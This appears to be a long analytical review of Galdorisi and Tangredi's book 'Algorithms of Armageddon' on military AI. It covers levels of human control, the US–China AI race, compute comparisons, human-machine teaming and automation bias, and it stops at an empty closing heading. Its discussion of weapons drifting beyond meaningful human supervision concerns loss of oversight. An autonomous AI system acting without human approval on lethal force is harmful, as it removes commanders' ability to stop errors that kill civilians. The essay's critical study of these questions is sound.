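# "Algorithms of Armageddon" (2024) by George Galdorisi and Sam Tangredi: AI and the risk and conduct of war

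## The book, its authors and the terms it uses

*Algorithms of Armageddon*, subtitled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Wars*, is a short non-fiction book about military AI, meaning artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting sensor data to choosing targets. Its authors, George Galdorisi and Sam J. Tangredi, are retired US Navy captains. The Naval Institute Press of Annapolis, Maryland, published the hardcover on 12 March 2024, and a 248-page paperback followed in the spring of 2025. Galdorisi and Tangredi believe that the United States is losing a military AI race with China and Russia, in which each state builds and fields military AI for fear that its rivals will do so first. They want the American public to debate what to do.

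Robert O. Work, whose views are a good guide to Galdorisi and Tangredi's own, wrote the foreword to their book. As deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, he championed the Third Offset Strategy, which dates from 2014. Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) explain in an earlier paper, also titled *Algorithms of Armageddon*, that an offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength in one field by moving the contest to another. In the 1950s the United States countered the Warsaw Pact's larger armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. From the late 1970s it turned to precision weapons and the sensors that guide them. The third offset sought an advantage in AI, autonomy, and people and machines fighting as teams. Work later led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2021 the commission warned that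 America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

An early abstract from the publisher names "the layperson" as the intended reader. The Coronado Times, in *Local Authors Explore Impact of AI in "Algorithms of Armageddon"*, described the audience as people interested in national security and anyone overwhelmed by the hype around AI. Ana P. (2026), a CIA analyst who reviewed the book for the agency's journal, judged that novices in either military or technical matters can follow it. *Preparing Today for Tomorrow's AI Wars*, by Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, quotes the authors' promise of "a detailed and impartial picture" of military AI and where it might go. It also quotes a description of the book as "a frightening polemic". It is hard for one book to be both, and the authors' wish to alarm the reader is worth remembering wherever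 they report on the state of the AI race.

### Two naval careers

Galdorisi was a naval aviator for thirty years. He commanded two helicopter squadrons, an amphibious transport ship and an amphibious squadron, then spent five years as chief of staff of a carrier strike group, during which he led the American delegation in talks with the Chinese navy. By the time he wrote the book, he was Director of Strategic Assessments and Technical Futures at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy laboratory in San Diego. According to the summary of Galdorisi and Tangredi's talk (2021), *Algorithms of Armageddon*, he told the audience that the laboratory improves systems and makes them smarter but does not create them. He is also a novelist, whose work includes three volumes of the revived *Tom Clancy's Op-Center* series. His fondness for speculative fiction about future wars partly explains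 the book's later chapters.

Tangredi served in the Navy's surface ships and commanded a warship. He also led strategic planning teams in the Pentagon and earned a doctorate in international relations at the University of Southern California. When the book appeared, he held the Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. His best-known earlier work is *Anti-Access Warfare*, on how a state can keep a stronger navy out of its region, which the Chinese military had translated. In May 2021 he won the Naval Institute's general essay prize with an article on why AI can fail in great power competition. He argued that the side with the most accurate and deception-free data would have the advantage, even against an opponent with better AI.

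Both men worked for the Navy while they urged it to adopt more AI, and Galdorisi's laboratory does some of the work they recommend. They know the equipment well, but they also have a stake in their advice.

### From an anthology to a book

*Algorithms of Armageddon* grew out of *AI at War* (Tangredi and Galdorisi, 2021), a 464-page collection of essays on AI in naval warfare by more than thirty experts. The contributors included Robert Work and several retired admirals, one of them a former director of the National Security Agency. A library abstract describes *AI at War* as a case study of the US Navy and Marine Corps, though many of its findings apply to any armed service. The Coronado Times reported that Tangredi and Galdorisi realized while editing it that they had more to add. Galdorisi complained to the newspaper that people in the Defense Department talk about AI as something for the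 future, when the services could put fairly easy algorithms to work now.

The title *Algorithms of Armageddon* was in use almost three years before the book. *AI at War* came out on 15 April 2021, and on 3 June Galdorisi and Tangredi presented the paper *Algorithms of Armageddon: What Happens When We Insert AI Into Our Military Weapons Systems?* to a Defense Department speaker series. Their companion piece for the Army, *How Can the U.S. Army Effectively Leverage Leading-Edge Technologies?* (2021), followed on 7 July. The next day the Army podcast The Convergence released *Algorithms of Armageddon with CAPT (Ret.) George Galdorisi* (2021), a forty-minute episode on new technologies and on teams of people and machines.

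In the forty-page June paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi argue that the American military has to put more AI into its weapons and can do so without losing control of them. They say China and Russia are investing heavily and are open about their purpose, so the United States will fall behind if it doesn't do the same. They also think war now often moves too fast for the human brain to decide well. The captain of a sailing frigate often had hours or days to make a critical choice, whereas a captain today may have minutes or seconds.

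Their evidence for this is a list of disasters. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. In 2017 two destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. The authors grant that these accidents had many causes, but argue that in every case somebody had data that might have prevented the deaths if it had been properly sorted and displayed.

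That is plausible, though it relies heavily on hindsight, and a list of human errors doesn't show how often a machine would have erred in the same situations. One entry even supports the opposite conclusion. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet within a week and a half, killing three airmen. The batteries were running in automated mode, and investigators concluded that a person should have been supervising them.

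The paper proposes a moderate remedy. Galdorisi and Tangredi say designers must find the right amount of autonomy, as Goldilocks did with her porridge, and build it in from the start. Before anyone authorizes a weapon to fire, they want a human operator to see the arguments for and against the shot and the system's level of confidence that it has the right target. They think the obstacle is largely public fear, because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* have taught people to expect robots to turn on their makers. They attribute Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, to such fears. At the June talk, Galdorisi also stressed the need to calm the fear of killer robots.

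Despite its title, the 2021 paper contains no war scenario. The book has two chapters of scenarios, one on how a third world war might start and one on whether and how it might end. The publisher's description says the later chapters also raise the possibility of humans failing to control military AI. In 2021 the authors treated loss of control mainly as a worry that the military had to answer. By 2024 they partly shared that worry but still wanted more military AI, and much of the book's difficulty comes from holding both positions.

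The book has an introduction, eleven chapters and a brief conclusion. The introduction, "The Ruler of the World", takes its title from Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Chapter 1 explains what AI is and why it matters, chapter 2 how it developed, and chapter 3 what China and Russia are doing with it. Chapter 4 covers the reasons for putting AI into weapons. Chapter 5 is about robots fighting alongside people. Galdorisi and Tangredi call this an "untested theory" in the chapter title, a notable admission given how much the Third Offset Strategy depends on it. Chapter 6 is about whether AI can make decisions better and faster, and chapter 7 about whether its use in weapons is inevitable. Chapter 8 covers the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Chapters 9 and 10 are about world war, and in chapter 11 Galdorisi and Tangredi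 call for a national dialogue on military AI.

### The working vocabulary

Everything else in the book depends on big data, meaning collections of digital information too large for people to sort by hand. These are typically terabytes or petabytes in size (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), according to the New York Journal of Books review of the book. Chris O'Flaherty (2025), reviewing it for the British journal *The Naval Review*, reports that Galdorisi and Tangredi regard such data as the fuel of AI, especially when it is "clean", meaning checked for quality and correctly labelled. For example, a program learning to recognize warships needs many pictures of ships, with the destroyers labelled as destroyers.

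O'Flaherty reports that Galdorisi and Tangredi define machine learning as a computer changing how it decides as it takes in more data, a definition few specialists would dispute. Their definition of AI is more unusual. O'Flaherty describes it as self-learning, in which the system compares its predictions with what happened and corrects its errors by adding lines of code to its own program. The account in New York Journal of Books is looser, with AI made up of an algorithm, big data, and the algorithm's ability to learn as it runs on continually updated data.

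Researchers, by contrast, now generally use "AI" for the wide field and "machine learning" for one family of methods within it. Much machine learning works by comparing a prediction with the outcome and correcting for the error, so the book's definition of AI mostly describes machine learning. A modern system usually learns by adjusting numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly one part of its network affects another, rather than by writing itself new code. The surrounding program stays as its engineers left it. Some AI systems do write software, but that is separate from how they learn. Many systems also stop learning once their makers release them. A target-recognition program whose numbers never change after delivery is still AI in the ordinary sense, and an armed force may prefer it that way because testers can then examine the same program that the crew will use.

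Galdorisi and Tangredi's 2021 anthology defined AI more broadly, as "the capability of a machine to imitate human behaviour", according to *AI at War*, a review of the book in the Naval Review. By that definition, AI can be as simple as a program that does a junior radar operator's job and starts tracking the echo of an aircraft.

Whether a weapon counts as AI depends on the definition used. US warships carry a radar-guided gun, the Close-In Weapon System (CIWS), as a last defence against incoming missiles. The Navy has used it against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, according to New York Journal of Books. The gun, which dates from around 1980, follows rules that engineers wrote in advance to detect a fast object closing on the ship, assess from its speed and course whether it is a threat, and fire. It counts as AI under the anthology's definition but not under the one O'Flaherty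 reports, because it does not learn.

It can still be an autonomous weapon under either definition, because the term has nothing to do with learning. Galdorisi and Tangredi quote the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which they say was updated in 2017 and which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A simple machine can meet that test, while a very sophisticated one that always waits for permission does not. Galdorisi and Tangredi say autonomy concerns the machine's relationship to its human controller, not its intelligence.

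They describe that relationship by the person's role in the machine's decisions. Catherine Batch's *Book Review* for the Australian Army Research Centre sets out the book's three categories, which the ship's gun can illustrate. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends an action and a person must approve it. The gun tracks the missile, but a sailor has to give the order to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person supervises and can step in. The crew sets the gun to automatic, and a sailor watches with a hand near the stop switch. With a human out of the loop, the machine decides and acts with no human oversight of the individual decision, as the gun would if the crew left it on automatic and walked away.

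The hardware is identical in all three cases, so a single label for a weapon can mislead. New York Journal of Books calls CIWS semi-autonomous. In the 2021 paper, "semi-autonomous" means that a human is in the loop, so the term fits the gun only while a sailor must approve each engagement.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is also unclear. In the paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi use "out of the loop" only for machines that people cannot stop, while Batch's summary of the book uses it for machines that no one oversees. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers three kilometres in about ten seconds. A supervisor who needs most of that time to work out what is happening has little chance to use a stop switch. Batch reports the same concern, that decisions might come too quickly for a person to intervene.

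Galdorisi and Tangredi also refer throughout their work to a different loop, the OODA loop, which comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle a fighter pilot goes through in combat. Boyd held that the side that completes the cycle faster wins, because its opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. To be "inside" an enemy's OODA loop is to act before the enemy can respond. A human in the loop, by contrast, is a restraint on one's own machine, and waiting for that person's approval slows the cycle.

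Galdorisi and Tangredi propose human-machine teaming to combine machine speed with human judgment, with the machine and the person each doing part of a task. Their standard example, in the paper and, according to Gerstell, again in the book, is the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone that can stay up for thirty hours and could scout ahead of a carrier group. At the time of the paper, its operator had to watch hours of video of mostly empty sea. Galdorisi and Tangredi would have the drone send pictures only when it meets a ship, and alert the operator only when the ship behaves oddly, for instance by leaving the shipping lane or failing to broadcast its identity. The commander would still decide how to respond.

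Scouting leaves time for that division of labour, but defence against a missile may not. Work had already allowed for this exception in a 2015 speech quoted in the paper, saying that people alone should decide when to use lethal force, but that a force under attack at machine speed wants a machine that can protect it. The Pentagon directive leaves room for a similar exception. The paper presents it as policy to keep humans in the loop, yet the quoted passage requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a captain who judges the danger great enough to switch the gun to automatic has arguably exercised that judgment.

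## Why the authors say the United States must win a military AI race

Galdorisi and Tangredi want more military AI despite its dangers because they fear the alternative more. Gerstell quotes them as not wanting to "face an algorithm of Armageddon", but also not wanting "other nations to be able to use military AI to control us". Their case for racing has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives a large military advantage.
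2. China and Russia are pursuing it with fewer legal and moral restraints than the United States.
3. AI makes tyranny more effective.
4. Nobody can now prevent states from turning AI into weapons.
5. The United States is falling behind.
6. Therefore the United States must make an extraordinary effort to win the race.

Galdorisi and Tangredi's argument depends most on the claim that the United States is falling behind, which is also the premise that current evidence supports least.

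### How large the advantage is

In their 2021 paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi rely mostly on what officials said about AI. Mark Esper told the Senate in 2019, shortly before he became defense secretary, that whoever masters AI first will dominate the battlefield "for many, many, many years". A House of Representatives task force wrote in 2020 that the winner of the AI race would hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable" advantage. Both statements are predictions and include little about what AI does in a battle.

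Their historical example, the Gulf War of 1991, is better. They quote the analyst Bruce Berkowitz on the war, in which the American-led coalition lost about 240 people and Iraq about 10,000. Berkowitz says this was because the Americans could see at night, cross a featureless desert without getting lost, and hit a target with a single bomb nine times out of ten. So a lead in technology can decide a war, at least when the technology works and the opposing army is much weaker.

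New military AI doesn't always work. Lawfare describes how Project Maven, the Pentagon program to analyse drone video, began with a demonstration by a startup that had received $120,000 to train a model. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Robert Work, who later wrote the book's foreword, was in the audience and approved the project in April 2017. The team had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of the year, but the special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it.

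Galdorisi and Tangredi are more cautious about AI in the book than the officials they quoted in 2021. Batch reports that they consider AI's abilities over-hyped and doubt that it can change the outcome of a war on its own. Syed Ahmed Ali, who reviewed the book for the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, writes that they think AI's present use is mostly limited to processing large amounts of data. Their view is sensible, but it makes an insurmountable advantage harder to believe in. A footnote in the 2021 paper also quotes the historian Max Boot, who thinks military advantage often goes to whoever best works out how to use "a widely available tool or weapon", rather than to its inventor. If Boot is right, a country with the world's best AI could still lose to one that used ordinary AI well.

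### Whether China and Russia are less restrained

According to O'Flaherty, Galdorisi and Tangredi believe that some of the West's adversaries develop AI faster and more effectively because they worry less about legal details and moral consensus. On this view, the West would see how far its scruples had set it back only in a war against an equal opponent, when it would be too late to catch up. The claim may be true, but it is convenient, since nothing that happens in peacetime could refute it.

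Galdorisi and Tangredi were more tentative in 2021, when they wrote that authoritarian rivals "may not be as committed" to keeping a human in the loop, and that this seemed especially true of Russia. For Russia, they cited a magazine article by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, and a US Army blog post about Russian ground robots. Galdorisi once appeared on the Army podcast The Convergence. Its episode *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* describes the same "asymmetry in ethics", but the episode's introduction cites only Chinese officers' hopes for AI and Putin's remark about ruling the world.

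Ali objects that the book makes little use of Chinese and Russian officials and military officers as sources. He thinks this weakens its claims about Chinese and Russian "incompetence", a word that is hard to reconcile with the book's picture of China winning. His objection is a good one. To know what limits a foreign army puts on its weapons, you have to read its doctrine and rules, and American descriptions of them are a poor substitute.

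The 2021 paper does quote some official material. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council called for AI in military command and for closer integration of military and civilian work. This clearly shows ambition, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese officer must approve a shot. The paper also quotes a Center for Naval Analyses study of Russia, which found that military AI there has followed many of the same trends as in other developed militaries. If so, Russia is less unusual than the authors suggest.

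Galdorisi and Tangredi also give a simpler explanation for Russia's interest in military AI. According to Batch, they think Russia's population of fighting age is shrinking and that Russia hopes drones, autonomous systems and decision aids will fill the gap. A shortage of recruits is a good reason to want these systems, but it doesn't help Russia build them, so Russia's interest is not clear evidence that it is winning a race.

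### AI as a tool of tyranny

O'Flaherty writes that Galdorisi and Tangredi worry less about AI taking control than about some humans using it to control others. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Rear Admiral Nevin Carr, a former chief of naval research, says America's potential opponents will try to use AI "to dominate us" and that America will need military AI of its own to prevent this.

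The authors' main example is China's social credit system. In O'Flaherty's summary, the Communist Party uses AI surveillance to instantly give each citizen a score that determines whether they may shop, travel or attend a sporting event. An occupying army could do the same to a defeated population with a few lines of new code and a mobile phone for every inhabitant.

China has no such national score. Vincent Brussee, who studied social credit for the German research institute MERICS, found a patchwork of mostly low-tech schemes, many of which exist to make companies obey regulations. The best-known penalties are for people who ignore a court order to pay a debt. Courts blacklist them, and they can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they pay. Some cities have experimented with points for good behaviour, which officials often enter by hand. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often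 confused with the government's plans, was a private company's opt-in rating that earned customers perks such as waived deposits. Very little of this depends on AI, though some of it is harsh and a blacklist can punish people unfairly.

Xinjiang would have been a much better example. Police there combined checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and personal records in a system that flagged people for investigation, and the authorities sent many Uyghurs to detention camps. Xinjiang also shows that the occupation scenario would take more than a few lines of code. The police had identity records for the whole population and many officers to staff the checkpoints and make arrests. An invader would have to build all of that, and people could evade phone surveillance by leaving their phones at home.

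Economists have found stronger support for the general claim that AI helps autocrats. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition systems after local unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers. So the third premise is probably true, at least for surveillance in a state that is already strong.

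AI-assisted tyranny is a weaker reason for a military race than Galdorisi and Tangredi think. Better American weapons would not stop the Chinese government from watching its own citizens. Such tyranny is a reason for the United States to arm only if China can also impose it on other countries by force or threats, which takes ships, missiles and soldiers as well as software.

### The genie and the bottle

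Galdorisi and Tangredi argue in chapter 7 that the weaponization of AI is now inevitable and that "the genie is already out of the bottle". New York Journal of Books gives the example of the self-driving car, whose technology an army could easily adapt to drive a tank. A government that wanted to keep AI out of weapons would also have to control much of civilian engineering. Gerstell connects the genie remark to the drone war in Ukraine, where he says machines already fight machines with little human intervention. Galdorisi and Tangredi had already written in 2021 that an AI arms race is "a natural development" of competition between great powers.

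Ali reports another reason, that humans can't match the speed and reliability of machines. The book's example is the Iranian air defence officer who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The officer had received a warning of cruise missiles, could not reach his commanders for permission to fire, and launched two missiles, killing 176 people. A better system might have identified the airliner, but a machine with the same false warning and no working link to headquarters might have fired sooner. Even if machines would do better, that would be a reason to adopt them and wouldn't prove that everyone will.

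The evidence is convincing that AI will spread and that armed forces will use it, but that doesn't mean they must let machines choose targets without a person approving the shot. Galdorisi and Tangredi seemed to accept this in 2021, when they wrote that putting AI into military systems is a question of "how much?" rather than either-or. If governments can still choose how much, the most dangerous uses are not inevitable. Treating them as inevitable is a mistake, because a general who is sure the enemy will remove human approval has a reason to remove it first.

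### Civil-military fusion and Silicon Valley

*Algorithms of Armageddon* attributes much of America's lag behind China to the relationship between government and companies in each country. Under China's policy of civil-military fusion, the state makes commercial technology available to the armed forces. Batch reports that, according to the book, Beijing has forced companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to hand over their AI. In the United States, export controls, procurement rules and transparency requirements keep commercial and military work apart. The book also says that American firms have sold AI to China, where engineers took it apart and adapted it for military use.

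They also accuse Silicon Valley of being "somewhat ambivalent" about defence, and therefore about national security. Their usual example is Google, which decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after employees protested in 2018 against taking part in "the business of war". In 2021 Galdorisi and Tangredi found this especially worrying because Maven had "nothing to do with armed unmanned systems". That was a narrow defence, because although Maven's software sorted video and did not fire weapons, armies look for objects in drone footage partly to attack them. The employees therefore had reason to connect the work with war.

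Gerstell replied that the charge of ambivalence was "a bit dated or at least exaggerated" even for a book written in 2023. Investors were eagerly backing startups that wanted to sell to the Pentagon, and large technology companies had become less reluctant after Russia invaded Ukraine. Later events have supported him. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and that July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Breaking Defense describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "plunging into defense work" in search of customers and names Apple as a company that has refused.

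Maven did much to bring this about. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that China's rising military played a part in its origin. The Cipher Brief's review of her book, *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet*, identifies the "fusion of Silicon Valley and the national security state" as one of its themes. In *Militarising Big Tech*, the anthropologist Roberto González also calls the American technology industry and military "increasingly fused", which he deplores. Galdorisi and Tangredi reserve that word for China, but a defence website and a critic of the military both apply it to the United States, so the contrast between the two countries has become much weaker.

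Some companies still set conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic was already selling to the military and objected to only two uses, so its refusal doesn't show much ambivalence about military work. A government that punishes a supplier over its terms also doesn't seem to keep a respectful distance from private industry. The important difference from China is that an American company can refuse publicly and sue.

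### Is the United States losing?

O'Flaherty quotes Galdorisi and Tangredi's claim that America is losing the race and needs "an extraordinary effort to catch up". Whether America is behind in late 2026 depends on what one measures.

The American lead is largest in computing capacity, the supply of chips for training and running AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's main chip at the site is about three-quarters as powerful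 as an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips are two and a half times as powerful as an H100. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's total production to provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia's.

China's advantage in the AI race is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's enormous construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States. For now, China is short of good chips, largely because of American export controls, and spare electricity can't fully make up for that.

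The two countries' models are much closer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models behind by an average of seven months and a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. That same month, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index showed a performance gap of only 2.7%. The index also has China ahead in robots and highly cited research, and the United States ahead in private investment. A small gap in test scores is consistent with a lag of several months, since the best models often have similar scores.

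In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten the leading American models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software. The headline overstated China's progress. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the frontier in cyber tests, which included writing programs to exploit security flaws and are closer to military work than web design is. But the gap seems to be shrinking. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had estimated that openly available models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

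None of this measures military AI directly. A missile needs only a tiny fraction of a data center's computing capacity, and a seven-month lead means little if an armed force takes five years to buy the software. Galdorisi and Tangredi could therefore be right that America is slow to use what its companies invent. But adoption is hard to compare because both countries' armed forces keep much of it secret, and the best-known American example is encouraging, since The Wire China reports that every US military command now has the Maven system. The claim that America is losing to China is unproven for military use and wrong for the underlying technology. The claim is even weaker for Russia, which has produced no frontier models in the period Epoch AI covers.

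### Winning or keeping up

Accounts of the book differ on what the extraordinary effort is meant to achieve. Galdorisi and Tangredi use the phrase "catch up", though in 2021 they wanted the military to "outpace" its competitors. Admiral James Stavridis, a former NATO commander, writes in his endorsement that the United States must "win". Kevin Boyce, a retired Marine who summarized the book for the US Army War College, says that America must master the algorithms of war "to remain dominant". These can't all describe the same situation, because a country that has to catch up is not dominant.

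The premises support keeping up in military AI rather than winning a race. To stop another state from using military AI to control Americans, the United States needs forces that can defeat or deter an attack, and it can have those without being ahead in everything. Robert Work's commission, which the authors quoted in 2021, warned that America would "almost certainly lose" in the future without widespread use of AI. That is a reason to adopt AI widely, which a country in second place can also do.

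To establish that the United States must win, Galdorisi and Tangredi would also need to show that the leader gains a decisive advantage and keeps it. The short delay between American and Chinese models suggests that leads are hard to keep. So does the White House science adviser's accusation, reported by The Decoder, that Moonshot trained its own model on an American model's answers. Winning would matter a great deal if a small lead could quickly grow into a huge one, perhaps because AI was improving itself. But the book presents military AI chiefly as a way to sort data and help commanders decide, which doesn't suggest that a small lead would grow this way.

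Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who also endorsed the book, warned in an interview with Carnegie Council about applying the arms race analogy to AI. The United States and China can't both win a race, though both can avoid falling far behind. If each insists on winning, each has a reason to rush and skip the safeguards that Galdorisi and Tangredi want on autonomous weapons.

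## Human control, machine speed and how a world war might start

Apart from the race with China, Galdorisi and Tangredi's main reason for putting AI into weapons is that war has become too fast for people. Their 2021 paper quotes Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army's research laboratory, who expected "human cognitive bandwidth" to become the tightest constraint on the battlefield. According to New York Journal of Books, they also argue in the book that modern sensors produce more information than commanders and their staffs can combine and act on.

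Having too much information is a different problem from having too little time. Software can sort the information and leave the decision to a person. But when time is too short, even a well-informed person may be too slow, and the obvious solution is to let the machine decide. Most of Galdorisi and Tangredi's examples are about bad information, but they use these examples to argue about speed.

### The airliner over Tehran

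The book's example of the Iranian officer who shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight 752, is one of these. On 8 January 2020 Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected the United States to strike back. The 2021 paper, relying on news reports from that week, attributes the disaster to a false warning and a failed link to headquarters, but investigators later found a more mundane cause.

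Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* describes the Iranian aviation authority's first findings. The crew of a mobile missile launcher had moved it and forgotten to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast therefore seemed to be coming from the southwest. The crew tried to report it within thirty seconds, but the message never reached the coordination centre, which had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have spotted the mistake. The crew then fired, despite a standing order not to fire without permission.

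Iran has not proved this account, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called plausible but unsupported by evidence. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, which drew on classified information, found that the launcher's specifications were consistent with a misalignment and that the operator probably did mistake the airliner for an attacker. But it put much of the blame on his superiors. The launcher had probably been running for six hours, and nine other flights had left the same airport that morning. The crew had very likely consulted headquarters about several of them, so headquarters had many chances to notice the error. Senior officials had also kept the airspace open while air defences beside an international airport were on high alert.

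AI could have helped here. Even a simple program could have compared each radar track with the airport's departures. After two or three airliners had apparently arrived from the direction of Iraq exactly when flights were taking off, the program could have warned the crew that the launcher was misaligned. But the warning would have corrected bad information, and the crew had hours to act on it.

AI could also have made things worse. A program that relied on the launcher's alignment would have been as wrong as the crew, while giving a precise but incorrect bearing. If it had been allowed to fire on its own, the order to wait for permission would not have protected anyone. Software in the launcher also could not have closed the airspace.

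Two American cases in *Algorithms of Armageddon* are harder to solve with better data. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS *Stark* did not at first treat an approaching Iraqi jet as a threat, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his crew. Fourteen months later the captain of the *Vincennes*, with the *Stark* in mind, fired on an Iranian airliner. A machine also needs a threshold for firing, and reducing the risk of waiting too long increases the risk of firing too soon. Better sensors reduce both risks, but someone still has to choose which error to risk. The advantage of a machine is that commanders can make that choice calmly before the ship sails.

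### Does human-machine teaming work?

Galdorisi and Tangredi's preferred answer is human-machine teaming, which O'Flaherty calls a recurring theme of the book. In their 2021 paper, the Triton scout drone would pick out suspicious ships and work out how to report them. Before launch, the commander would decide how much risk of interception to accept. The drone would then choose the radio path that the enemy was least likely to overhear, or fly back towards the flagship if every path was too risky. For an armed drone following a suspected terrorist, the software would prepare answers to the questions a senior officer is likely to ask, such as how certain the identification is, whether it rests on a face, a voice or a pattern of behaviour, who else might die, and what might be lost by waiting. Both are sensible uses of a machine, and a person has time to think in both cases.

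The authors' evidence that teams of humans and machines beat machines alone comes from chess. According to O'Flaherty's summary, after IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, knowledgeable people using chess programs comprehensively beat supercomputers. In the best-known case, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player.

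That result is out of date, and chess no longer supports the idea that a team of people and machines will always beat a machine. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one is usually wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game is a draw. People added a lot while they could see weaknesses in the programs, but less as those weaknesses disappeared. Human help may stay useful for longer in war, because the rules change and the enemy hides his forces.

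Experiments on other tasks are also discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while teams did better when they had to create something. Combining the two helped when the person was better alone and tended to hurt when the AI was. Few of the tasks resembled combat, so the study does not settle the military question, but deciding whether a radar track is hostile is closer to the tasks where teams did badly. Galdorisi and Tangredi are right to call teaming an "untested theory" in their chapter title.

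### From supervisor to spectator

The trouble with teaming is clearest in a missile attack. At first a captain uses AI to identify incoming missiles and recommend which to shoot at, and approves each shot. But checking each recommendation takes several seconds while more missiles approach, so the captain lets the system fire by itself, ready to stop it if necessary. The enemy, which has also bought faster software, now sends more missiles from more directions. The captain sees a dozen engagements on the screen, knows only what the system displays about them, and has no time to check any. The captain is still on the loop and can stop the system, but can't tell whether doing so would save an airliner or lose the ship.

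Each step is reasonable and follows from the same need for speed that justified the AI. Batch reports that Galdorisi and Tangredi see the danger and regard human oversight as essential. In a 2021 paper, they asked whether people were ready for machines "to operate inside our OODA loops", that is, to act faster than their own commanders can decide. Yet they later list working inside the enemy's decision loop "as well as ours" as a benefit, because it spares the operator from deciding under stress.

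More time would not solve the whole problem. In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating, a journalist at Vox, asks what a human in the loop is worth if all of that person's information comes from AI. Researchers call trusting a machine too readily automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-trust it, and greater knowledge reduced the bias. Training should therefore help, though a short course might make the bias worse.

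The wargaming blogger RMN (2024), in *Book Shelf 24-19 ~ OODDA, Flux, and the Algorithms of Armageddon*, quotes Galdorisi and Tangredi's suggestion in chapter 10 that people contribute doubt, as a fifth step in the OODA loop between deciding and acting. Keating's example of such doubt is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported an American missile launch in 1983. Petrov suspected an error and waited. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. But doubt takes time, which Galdorisi and Tangredi say modern war does not allow.

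The best way to keep human control is to have people make decisions earlier and to limit where machthe machines act at their own speed. A captain who allows the ship's guns to fire automatically at fast incoming objects for the next ten minutes, over a stretch of sea without civilian traffic, has made a real decision. A building on a target list does not move, so there is seldom a similar reason to rush an attack on it.

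### Deception, responsibility and the laws of war

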